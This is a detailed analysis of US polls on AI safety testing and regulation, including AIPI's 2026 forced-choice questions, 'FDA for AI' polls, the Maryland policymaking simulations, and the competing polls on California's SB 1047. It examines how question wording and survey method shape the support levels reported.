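News reports can present a preference between two policies as support for the one chosen. *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, in the AI publication Transformer, reported that 73% "supported" safety measures along with approval by a government board. Transformer had commissioned the January 2025 poll. Respondents had said they preferred this package to no regulation, and some may have disliked the idea of a board.

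AIPI says most of the forced choices in its June 2026 poll pair each option with "its strongest objection". That description is generous for the question about no regulation, since few people want no regulation. Voluntary testing is a more serious alternative, and AIPI offered it in a separate question.

### Required or voluntary review

The voluntary option in that question would let each AI company decide whether to give the government its top models for testing before release. The required option would make companies submit those models for a government safety review first. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 65% preferred required review, 22% preferred voluntary review and 14% were not sure.

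This question measures support for a legal requirement better than AIPI's other forced choices. The government examines a model before release under both options, so they differ mainly in whether the company can refuse. The voluntary option was also close to actual policy, since Trump had signed his order on voluntary access eight days before the interviews began.

The 22% chose an option that includes tests, so they weren't rejecting them. Adding the two groups together doesn't show that 87% want government testing, because respondents couldn't choose to have none. ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026), a May poll of Republicans, did include that option, and 12% chose it.

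Support for required review, at 65%, was lower than the 71% for the testing bill, but the bill would have companies do the testing. The same poll also asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review process before release, without specifying whether companies would have to take part, and 65% supported it. That question is a closer comparison, and it suggests that offering voluntary review as an alternative didn't reduce support. Most people who support review apparently want it to be compulsory, although the published totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

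In AIPI's next question, 69% of respondents wanted the government to review advanced models more actively, while 19% wanted it to avoid new review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly. AIPI introduced the question by mentioning both foreign competition and serious national security risks.

In Demand Progress' September 2025 survey, 57% of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it slowed progress, compared with the 79% who wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release (*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*, 2025). The 22-point gap is probably due partly to the mention of slower progress and partly to the mention of government.

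### Government-led or company-led standards

In June 2026, AIPI also asked who should be in charge of safety standards. In response, 62% chose government-led standards, with federal officials setting the standards and evaluating whether companies meet them. Another 24% chose company-led standards, with companies doing both jobs, and 14% were not sure.

Among people with an opinion, 72% chose the government, the same share that supported national security testing by government experts when asked whether they supported or opposed it. Support for government testing did not appear to be higher when people had to choose between it and letting companies check themselves.

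Some respondents may have preferred an option they weren't given, such as having the government write the standards and independent experts check them. Proposals for independent review have done well in other polls. People may also want both the government and companies involved. When Gallup asked who should make the rules and allowed more than one answer, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together.

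### Safety standards or a ban

A ban is the only alternative in these polls stricter than the safety option. In the 2026 versions, the ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved that they would be safe. This would in effect require proof of safety before a company builds a system, not just before release.

AIPI's respondents preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21% in June 2026. Unlike the people who chose no regulation, the 21% who chose the ban wanted tighter control than guardrails would provide. Many of them would presumably accept mandatory standards if a ban weren't available, so the 66% probably understates support for such standards.

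The ban did much better against no regulation, winning by 63% to 17%. AIPI interprets this more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for prohibition. That seems right, since support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails. Transformer wrote of the January 2025 version of this question that the public would rather ban AI development than have no regulation. But the proposed ban covered only systems larger than those in existence, and 34% of respondents were not sure.

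Support for the ban over no regulation was 15 points higher in June 2026 than in January 2025, far more than chance would explain. Most of the difference came from a drop in undecided respondents, since the share choosing no regulation only fell from 18% to 17%. The question's wording also changed from systems "larger" than existing ones to systems "more powerful" than them, and the 2026 sample consisted of likely voters.

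In all four polls with the three pairings, safety measures beat both the ban and no regulation, and the ban beat no regulation. That makes mandatory safety measures the most widely acceptable of the three policies, but AIPI never asked respondents to choose between the guardrails package and voluntary testing.

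## Support for government approval on the model of drug testing

Since early 2023, pollsters have asked Americans several times whether the government should regulate AI the way it regulates new drugs. Between 50% and 81% have supported some version of the idea, but the lowest and highest figures come from very different questions. The early questions were about an agency, while two later surveys described a test that an AI program would have to pass.

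### An FDA for AI, early 2023

Monmouth University (2023) interviewed 805 adults by phone from January 26 to 30, 2023. It asked whether they favored or opposed having a federal agency regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". Fifty-five percent were in favor, 41% were opposed and 4% didn't know.

Public First (2023), a British research firm, surveyed 2,052 American adults online from March 8 to 19. Respondents rated five policies, including a new agency similar to the FDA to regulate the use of new AI models, from 1 (a very bad idea) to 7 (a very good idea). Half gave the agency a 5 or higher, 23% gave it a 3 or lower, 14% chose the midpoint and 13% didn't know. It was the most popular of the five policies, followed by a tax on the use of AI models, which 33% rated 5 or higher.

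*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), the firm's write-up, reports majority support for the agency in every demographic group. That can't be right, because only half of the whole sample supported the agency, and the firm's tables put support among women at 46%. Dupont and colleagues may have meant that supporters outnumbered opponents, as they did among women, by 46% to 25%.

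On April 14, Rethink Priorities asked members of Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants, nearly the same question as Monmouth. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated from the 2,444 responses that 70% of adults would say yes, 21% would say no and 9% wouldn't know. They used a statistical model rather than ordinary weighting. It estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education and party, then predicts how a population with the country's actual mix of those traits would answer.

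| Poll | Method | Answers offered | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Phone, probability sample | Favor or oppose | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Public First, March 2023 | Online | Scale from 1 to 7, or don't know | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Online, opt-in sample | Yes, no or don't know | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |

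### Why the three results differ

The undecided share probably explains much of the difference between Monmouth and Public First. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when respondents volunteered it, and few did. Public First gave people two ways to avoid taking a side, and 27% used one of them. Support was five points higher in Monmouth's poll than in Public First's, and opposition was 18 points higher. Only the gap in opposition exceeds the margin of error of about ±6 points. People without a firm view may mostly reject a new agency when they have to choose, as the agency polls from later in 2023 also suggest.

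That explanation doesn't fit Rethink Priorities' result. Few of its respondents were undecided either, yet opposition was half as high as in Monmouth's poll. Leaving out undecided respondents widens the gap in support from 15 points to 20. Chance can't account for the gap, because the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is only about ±6 points. That includes Monmouth's margin of ±5.7 points, which is large for a sample of 805 and implies a design effect of about 2.7.

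Wording may explain some of the gap. Rethink Priorities asked whether AI should be "regulated by a federal agency" and put the comparison with the FDA in parentheses, so someone who wanted AI to be regulated could say yes without thinking about drug approval. In a November 2022 poll that Elsey and Moss cite, 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI. A yes-or-no question may also encourage agreement more than one that offers "favor" and "oppose". Public First's wording emphasized creating something new, which may have put off people who dislike adding to the government.

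Monmouth's higher opposition could also come from its survey method, since it was the only one of the three to use a probability sample or live interviewers. Elsey and Moss tested whether their sample was too accustomed to being online by weighting it for how often people used the internet, and the estimates barely changed. But that weighting can't correct for other differences between people who join a survey pool and everyone else, and it can't account for people who never go online.

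Attitudes to AI don't explain why support was higher in the Rethink Priorities poll than in Monmouth's. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll, and Elsey and Moss found that people who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose an FDA-style regulator. The Rethink Priorities sample should therefore have been less supportive. Part of the difference in optimism may be due to wording, since Monmouth described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". Monmouth also asked about job losses, cheating students and armed drones before it asked about the agency. That description and those questions should also have made its respondents keener on regulation.

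Opinion may have changed as well. In late March, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development, and Rethink Priorities asked about that pause in the same survey. If the survey followed the order of the write-up, respondents read about the letter just before the question on regulation. Still, these polls can't separate a change in opinion from the changes in method and wording.

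The comparison with the FDA doesn't seem to have added support. Among people with an opinion, support ranged from 57% to 77% in polls that made the comparison and from 62% to 80% in other 2023 polls that asked about an AI regulator without mentioning drugs. The 62% came from the Vanderbilt poll, whose respondents had to choose a side. AI Impacts lists an April Ipsos poll in which 69% supported an oversight body for AI and 18% opposed it, or 79% support among people with an opinion.

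None of the three FDA questions mentioned a safety test or the consequences for a model that failed one. The FDA also inspects factories and recalls food, so respondents could interpret "similar to the FDA" in different ways. These polls are better evidence of support for a regulator than of support for keeping untested models off the market.

### How the Maryland surveys worked

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation described the rule in much more detail. It surveyed 3,610 registered voters from February 16 to 23, 2024, and 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. Both samples came from opt-in online panels.

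The program calls its method a "policymaking simulation". According to Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text to check that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available. The researchers revised the text in response. They also tested its readability to make sure that someone with a high school education could follow it.

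Respondents first read a briefing on what AI is and what it might achieve, including new drugs, earlier tumor detection and trillions of dollars in economic growth. They then read about harms AI programs had already caused, such as false information, biased decisions and stolen data. They also read that some people fear highly autonomous AI could escape human control, and that some experts consider this fear exaggerated.

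Next, the briefing described two approaches to regulation. The government can act after a product has harmed people, or it can try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring new drugs to pass tests before they go on the market. Respondents then read a proposal to require any new AI program meant for decisions with a significant impact on people to pass a series of tests before general use. The examples included programs that decide who gets a loan, a job, food stamps or coverage for medical treatment.

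The tests would check whether the program follows regulations and professional best practices, protects data against hacking and avoids unintended bias. The government or an independent third party it had verified would run them. A program that didn't pass "would not be approved for general use".

Respondents then read ten arguments, alternately for and against the proposal, and said how convincing they found each one. After seeing a summary of the proposal again, they rated its acceptability from 0 to 10 and then said whether they favored or opposed it.

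The presentation gave each side five arguments, and the first argument against the proposal directly attacked the comparison with drugs. But the comparison appeared in the neutral briefing, before any of the arguments, and nearly all the concrete cases of harm appeared in the arguments for testing. One described a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people who had received unemployment insurance. The arguments against relied on general claims about markets, innovation and bureaucracy. Opponents may not have had comparable cases to offer, but a story about people losing their homes is easier to remember than a point about compliance costs.

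The surveys also had no comparison group that answered the final question without the briefing, so they show what people thought after considering the proposal but not how much the briefing changed their minds.

### The arguments and the final vote

In the 2025 survey, between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. The 2024 survey used the same wording for the arguments, so the results are comparable apart from the change of sample. The table shows both years' results, taken from the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

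| Argument | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For: government should prevent mass harm, as with drugs and chemicals | 86% | 83% |
| For: companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | 84% |
| For: AI errors have already caused irreversible harm | 87% | 84% |
| For: companies use AI to profit at customers' expense | 87% | 82% |
| For: many AI programs are biased | 81% | 77% |
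| Against: acting before harm occurs will hurt innovation | 51% | 60% |
| Against: industry can test faster than government | 59% | 64% |
| Against: existing liability law is enough | 56% | 62% |
| Against: the market will punish harmful products | 49% | 59% |
| Against: federal officials will gain too much power and insert their own bias | 66% | 69% |

In the final vote, 81% favored the proposal and 19% opposed it in 2024, compared with 79% and 20% in 2025. Republicans and Democrats switched places as the more supportive party between the two years.

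Many respondents found arguments against the tests convincing but still supported them. In 2025, 69% found the argument about federal power convincing and 79% favored the proposal, so at least 48% must have done both. But fewer respondents called the arguments against testing "very" convincing (19% to 25%, depending on the argument) than the arguments for it (33% to 47%).

Respondents found every argument against testing more convincing in 2025 than in 2024, by an average of about six points. The largest increase, for the claim that the market will punish harmful products, was about ten points, well beyond what chance would explain. The arguments for testing lost about three points on average, so respondents weren't simply more willing to call every argument convincing. The public may have become more receptive to the industry's case, or the 2025 panels may have included more people who already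 were.

Support was weaker in the acceptability ratings than in the final vote. In 2025, 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point labeled "just tolerable", while 15% chose 5 and 15% rated it lower. Since 79% favored the proposal, at least 9% of the sample supported a rule they rated no better than tolerable. In 2024, 71% rated it above 5, so this measure was as stable as the vote.

The 2024 survey also helps explain the weaker results from early 2023. When the same voters were asked about a new federal agency for AI, again with arguments for and against, 74% were in favor, seven points below their support for the tests. People seem to like the testing requirement more than a new agency, so polls about an "FDA for AI" probably understate support for testing AI before release.

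### Has support changed?

The two-point fall from 81% to 79% is too small to count as a change. Treating both surveys as simple random samples, the formula for a difference between polls gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 3,610 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 1,202) = 0.026

or ±2.6 points. The 95% range for the change is therefore about −4.6 to +0.6 points. Because the range includes zero, the surveys can't show that support changed at all. Rounding also exaggerates the fall slightly, since the 2024 figure was 80.5% before rounding.

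These results are consistent with no change in support, but also with a fall of four points. A large fall is unlikely, and the surveys could have detected one. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74% between the same two surveys, well outside the margin of error. Support for government audits of AI programs already in use went from 77% to 78%.

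Weighting widens the range for the change, but the program doesn't report a design effect for 2025. It does report that the weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36 and averaged 1.0, so their variance can't be more than (2.36 − 1) × (1 − 0.13), or about 1.2, and the design effect can't be more than about 2.2. If it were that high in both years, the range would be about −5.9 to +1.9 points. The true design effect for 2025 is almost certainly lower, because reaching the maximum would require every respondent to have either the smallest or the largest weight. The 2024 report doesn't give enough detail to set a similar limit.

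The formula also doesn't account for the change from registered voters to all adults. In the Bullfinch Group's poll, support was three points higher among registered voters than among all adults. If the gap was similar for Maryland's question, that change alone could have produced a two-point fall, and support among registered voters might have stayed flat or even risen slightly. The survey companies changed too, and the 2025 questionnaire was available in Spanish.

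### Tests for lending software and tests for frontier models

The main limit of the Maryland surveys is that the proposal they asked about covers only AI programs used to make decisions in lending, hiring, health care and similar areas. A bank's loan-scoring software would have to be tested even if it were fairly simple, but a new chatbot would not, however capable it was, unless someone intended to use it for such decisions.

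The tests in the Maryland proposal would also check for different things. "Security" there means protecting a program's data and preventing others from hacking it, and doesn't include checking whether the program could help someone hack a power grid or build a biological weapon. Bias and compliance with regulations are central to the proposal but are rarely the main concern in debates about testing the most advanced models.

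The 81% and 79% are only indirect evidence of support for government approval of frontier models. They show that most people accept the principle of government approval for some AI, even after hearing the case against it. Support could be higher for frontier models because they might cause mass casualties, or lower because those dangers may seem remote, while people can easily imagine a computer turning down their loan or insurance claim.

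The 2024 survey asked separately about large-scale AI that could cause international harm. After a briefing and arguments, 77% wanted the United States to work toward an international agency to regulate it, according to Kull and colleagues. Countries would agree on rules, including one that human operators must always be able to shut the systems down, and the agency would inspect AI projects. This proposal comes closer to addressing frontier models, but it didn't require a model to pass a test before release.

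The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the testing proposal to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress. But a note in the program's questionnaire describes the bill as requiring impact assessments and making companies fix any problems found. Respondents were judging a stricter rule, under which the government could refuse approval, so the survey shouldn't be cited as a measure of support for the bill.

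### AIPI's drug-review question

In its June 2026 poll, AIPI asked directly about frontier models. It told respondents that some officials worry about red tape and slower innovation, while others think the most advanced models may need a safety review similar to the one for new drugs. Respondents then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after problems occurred. Under "safety review", the government would create a formal review process for the most advanced models before companies could release them widely.

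Respondents favored safety review by 68% to 20%, with 12% not sure. The margin of error on the 68% is about ±3.9 points, so true support could be above or below two thirds.

This question matches the models at issue better than the Maryland surveys do, but it describes government approval less fully. The comparison with drugs appears only in the introduction. The option doesn't say that a model has to pass the review, or that the government could block one that does badly. A respondent who knows how drug approval works would probably assume both, but another might imagine a review that only produces a report.

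In the same poll, mentioning drugs seemed to make little difference. Support among people with an opinion was 77%, the same as on AIPI's support-or-oppose question about a formal safety review, which didn't mention drugs. However, the two questions were only three places apart in the survey, and those in between were also about government review, so some respondents may have repeated an earlier answer.

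Opposition was 20% in both AIPI's poll and Maryland's 2025 survey. The 11-point difference in support nearly equals the share of undecided respondents in AIPI's poll, and Maryland's survey had no "not sure" option. The matching opposition figures may be partly a coincidence, given how different the questions were. But opposition was also close to 20% in the Public First and Rethink Priorities polls. Among the surveys that used the drug comparison, Monmouth's was the exception, with 41% opposed, and it was also the only one with a probability sample. No pollster has since repeated Monmouth's question by phone, so it is unclear whether online panels understate opposition to drug-style regulation of AI or whether Monmouth's result was unusual.

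## Support when testing is part of a named state bill

Most of the proposals in the polls discussed so far had no named backers or opponents. California's Senate Bill 1047 had both in 2024, and it included penalties for companies that broke its rules. Support for the bill ranged from 28% to 80% across polls, mainly because pollsters described it differently.

### What Senate Bill 1047 would have required

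State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold adapted from Biden's executive order. Before using or releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure, and put safeguards in place. The developer would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The state attorney general could have sued violators. The bill therefore mandated testing but did not require government approval.

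Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Anthropic gave it measured support after lawmakers adopted some of the changes it had proposed. The August 15 amendments replaced a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large, expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

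### The first polls, May to August 2024

In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% of 800 likely California voters supported a proposal to require companies to test their most powerful AI systems for safety risks before release. Respondents were also told that if a test showed a system could cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. Support rose to 82% after they read more about the bill's main provisions. The description included no argument against the bill. The firm conducted the interviews by phone and online from May 18 to 22. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned the poll, according to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine.

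For its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), AIPI interviewed 1,000 Californians online on July 9. It described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions. It then gave the supporters' case, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the opponents' case, about red tape and companies leaving California. Of those interviewed, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

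The same respondents supported most parts of the bill more than the bill itself. Support was 67% for testing large models for catastrophic capabilities (11% opposed), 70% for liability and 73% for an emergency shutdown. Opposition to the bill was nine points higher than opposition to its testing requirement, so at least 9% of the sample opposed the bill without opposing the tests. AIPI's *New Poll*, the press release on the survey, reports 73% support for the testing requirement, but that appears to be the shutdown figure.

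AIPI polled 1,000 California voters again on August 4 and 5. *Poll*, AIPI's release on the results, reported that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was up six points since July, which is within the margin of error for the change (about ±6.9 points), and opposition was up five. Among people with an opinion, support was 75% in July and 72% in August. Another AIPI poll in late August found 70% support, according to The American Prospect. Support thus rose across three polls in two months, but the rise did not last, as the jointly written poll in September found 62%.

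AIPI's early August poll also asked about changes Anthropic had proposed to the bill. Respondents preferred having the state enforce safety standards before a catastrophe (69%) to holding companies liable only after one (17%). They also favored keeping the Frontier Model Division, 56% to 16%, but lawmakers removed it ten days later.

### The Chamber of Commerce poll

The California Chamber of Commerce publicized a poll with a very different result. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from August 9 to 12. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

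Bold Decision's description of the bill left out safety testing and catastrophic harm. It said the bill would set up a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats". It then said companies might leave and take jobs with them, and included no opposing argument. Just before the description, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

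A Chamber spokesperson told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill, pointing to its financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but the description was misleading about who might pay them. A small startup would have been covered only if it spent over $100 million training a model, or over $10 million adapting one that was already covered. The planned office would mainly have issued guidance, received companies' certifications and promoted oversight, rather than deciding how models can be developed.

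The Chamber's poll is therefore poor evidence of what Californians thought of the bill, and better evidence of how they reacted to the case against it. Among people with an opinion, 62% opposed the bill after reading only criticism. When YouGov gave voters nationwide a sympathetic description in September, 87% of those with an opinion supported the bill. One-sided wording moved opinion in both directions, but moved fewer people to oppose the bill than to support it.

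### The national YouGov poll

YouGov interviewed 1,136 registered voters nationwide from September 11 to 13 for Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor of the bill. YouGov used almost the same description of the bill as David Binder Research and again gave no argument against it. In the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure.

This poll is better known for the 80% figure in the headline of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). That figure comes from the next question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it and has no "not sure" answer in the published results. Compared with the previous question, the favorable side gained two points and the unfavorable side gained eight. If few people changed sides, most of those who had been unsure said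 Newsom should reject the bill. In the national polls on independent review, by contrast, unsure people seemed to lean toward testing. Some respondents in this poll may have been reluctant to back a bill they had only just heard of, or one from another state.

### The poll both sides wrote

The best evidence is a poll of 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed SB 1047. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

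This poll deserves the most weight because Ball, a critic of the bill, helped word the question. He had reason to object to wording that made the bill sound harmless, while Colson had reason to object to wording that made it sound reckless. The question also covered more of the bill than the other polls' questions did. It mentioned safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, then gave an argument from each side. The interviews took place after the legislature passed the final text, so respondents weren't judging provisions that lawmakers later dropped.

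The poll's ratio of 2.5 supporters for each opponent is fairly reliable. Its stated margin of error is ±3.5 points, so the true ratio was probably between about 2.1 and 2.9, leaving aside any bias in the online panels.

The question did not mention testing, so it measured support for the whole bill rather than for the testing requirement. It also used a rather specialized opposing argument, that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Voters who had never thought about open-source AI may have found that less worrying than the Chamber's warning about jobs.

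Later questions in the poll gave more detail about the dispute, and the supporters' lead shrank. After reading further arguments, including that AI law should be left to the federal government, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. AIPI then listed prominent supporters, including Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and most of the state legislature, and prominent critics, including Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and many AI startups. After seeing these lists, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics, while 19% were unsure.

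In these questions, respondents chose which side they agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, so the drop from 62% to 48% doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Supporters still led, but by 15 points instead of 37. The drop was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, perhaps because the listed critics included prominent Democrats.

### Which words go with high and low support

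The table sets five of the descriptions side by side.

| Poll, 2024 | Testing | Enforcement | New state body | Case against the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September, national | Before release | Attorney general | Not mentioned | None | 78% | 12% |
| David Binder Research, May | Before release | Attorney general | Not mentioned | None | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Not mentioned | Attorney general can sue | Board | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |
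| AIPI, July | "Safety tests" | Liability for catastrophic harm | Not mentioned | Harm to innovation, red tape, companies leaving | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Not mentioned | Fines on small startups | Regulatory agency | Companies and jobs leaving | 28% | 46% |

Support differed most clearly between descriptions that included arguments against the bill and those that didn't. It was 77% or 78% without opposing arguments and around 60% when respondents read both sides. It fell below half only when respondents read just the opposing arguments and the description didn't mention safety. The polls also differed in other ways, so the gap of 15 to 19 points between the first two groups doesn't measure the effect of the arguments alone.

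Liability doesn't seem to put people off. In AIPI's July survey, it was slightly more popular than testing, and only 9% opposed it. The Chamber's poll presented the same kind of legal consequence as fines on small startups, so it asked people to picture a sympathetic company paying instead of a careless one. Support may depend more on who pays than on whether anyone has to pay.

The proposed new state body, the Frontier Model Division, had 53% support in July, the lowest of the eight parts of the bill AIPI asked about. Only 13% opposed it, and 34% were not sure. The joint poll mentioned a state board and still found 62% support for the bill, so the mention of an agency can't by itself explain the Chamber's result. The Chamber's phrase "state bureaucrats" and its omission of the safety rationale probably had a larger effect.

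The two most popular descriptions mention testing, but in the joint poll a bill won a clear majority with a description that didn't mention it. Safety protocols and audits may have given respondents much the same impression.

### Massachusetts, 2026

A later poll in Massachusetts provides less direct evidence than news coverage of it suggests. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) found 75% support and 13% opposition for a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for noncompliance. MassINC interviewed 1,264 registered Massachusetts voters by phone, text and online from June 23 to July 1, 2026. Anthropic, which backed AI safety legislation in the state, paid for the poll.

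The question didn't mention auditors or name a bill, so the result doesn't show support for third-party auditors. The state Senate passed a bill in July that requires independent reviews of the most advanced models at least every 120 days, but Senate Democrats didn't release their proposals until July 16, two weeks after the interviews ended, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). At that stage, auditors were only a topic for a commission to study.

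The reviews required by the Senate version would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt AI development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Anthropic supported the requirement, while OpenAI warned that it would slow the release of models that could help with cybersecurity. Respondents weren't told either company's view. The House version has no such rules, and in early December the two chambers were still negotiating, with a deadline of January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

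The poll gave a sympathetic description and no opposing argument, and support, at 75%, was close to the 77% and 78% for Senate Bill 1047 under similar conditions. In the question closest to testing, 85% favored making companies "regularly check" whether their systems could cause very serious harm. The least popular of the poll's nine rules, fining companies up to $1 million per violation, had 77% support. Strong support for the nine rules averaged 68% among all voters and 56% among Republicans, according to the slides in *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela, 2026). GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, mistakenly reported the 56% as average support for the rules.

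Only 13% of these voters had heard a great deal or a fair amount about lawmakers' efforts to write AI safety rules, so few of them were reacting to the political fight.

### How much support carries over to a bill

Testing keeps most of its support when it is part of a bill, but opposition is noticeably higher. Among people with an opinion, 71% backed Senate Bill 1047 in the jointly written poll, compared with 82% to 89% on most national questions about testing alone. Hearing an opposing argument can't fully explain the gap, since AIPI's national question about a testing bill in June 2026 included one and support still reached 85%. Senate Bill 1047 also provided for a new board and lawsuits, and its critics had more specific complaints. Differences between California and the country, or between 2024 and 2026, could also explain some of the gap.

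A state bill loses some support because some people would rather leave AI to the federal government. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government was the best place for AI safety policy and 25% preferred the states. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% still wanted only federal rules. In Massachusetts, 66% wanted the state to lead and 21% wanted it to wait for the federal government. Many people apparently prefer a national law but will accept a state one in the meantime.

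Support is also lower when people are asked what politicians should do. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 59% supported Senate Bill 1047, but only 47% said their state representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. At least 12% of respondents therefore supported the bill but did not say their representatives should vote for it. When asked about a representative who supported the bill, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

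## What Gallup, Pew and other general pollsters found

Groups that want stricter AI rules paid for many of the polls described so far, including those by AIPI and Demand Progress, so a skeptic could suspect that favorable wording produced the high support. Polls by organizations with no stake in AI policy help check for this, but they have seldom asked about a testing mandate directly. The closest questions were Ipsos' on companies' testing commitments, the University of Maryland's on tests for AI that makes decisions about people, and Verasight's on independent review. Most other general pollsters asked who should test AI, whether safety rules are worth slower development, whether the government regulates AI enough, or whether AI is developing too fast.

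### Who should test AI

In spring 2025, Gallup partnered with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to survey a nationally representative sample of adults from Gallup's randomly recruited panel. SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in AI and other technologies. It has an interest in AI policy, but its main concern is competition with China rather than slowing AI down.

Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it. These figures total 157%, so many respondents chose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government.

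Gallup asked who should run the tests, not whether the law should require them, so the 72% who chose independent experts can't be read as support for a testing mandate. The companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 had promised outside testing without a law requiring it. Someone happy with that arrangement could have chosen independent experts and still opposed a mandate, but some of the remaining 28% may have wanted a mandate with the government as the tester. Support for a law could therefore be higher or lower than 72%.

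Gallup found that 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. 54% wanted the government to write the rules, 53% wanted companies to write them together, and 16% would let each company write its own. Rules that companies agree on among themselves aren't laws, so the 97% includes people who would accept industry standards. About 43% wanted rules but didn't choose the government to write them.

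Between 26% and 54% of respondents must have chosen both government rules and independent testers, the combination closest to a mandate for independent testing. Support for such a mandate could be even higher than 54%, since a person might want Congress to require tests but leave the technical rules to industry.

The distrust of government and companies that may explain the appeal of independent experts was still widespread in 2026. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults that February and covered the survey in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were meant mainly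 to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 47% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, 20 points below the later 67%. Some of that difference could come from the wording rather than a loss of trust, because the earlier question asked about trust in the country and the later one about confidence in its government.

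Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults again in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust, job training and the economy, but has no results on testing or safety rules, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 findings held.

### Safety rules at the cost of speed

Gallup also found in 2025 that 80% of respondents said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The other 11% were unsure.

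In the same sample, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must have held both views.

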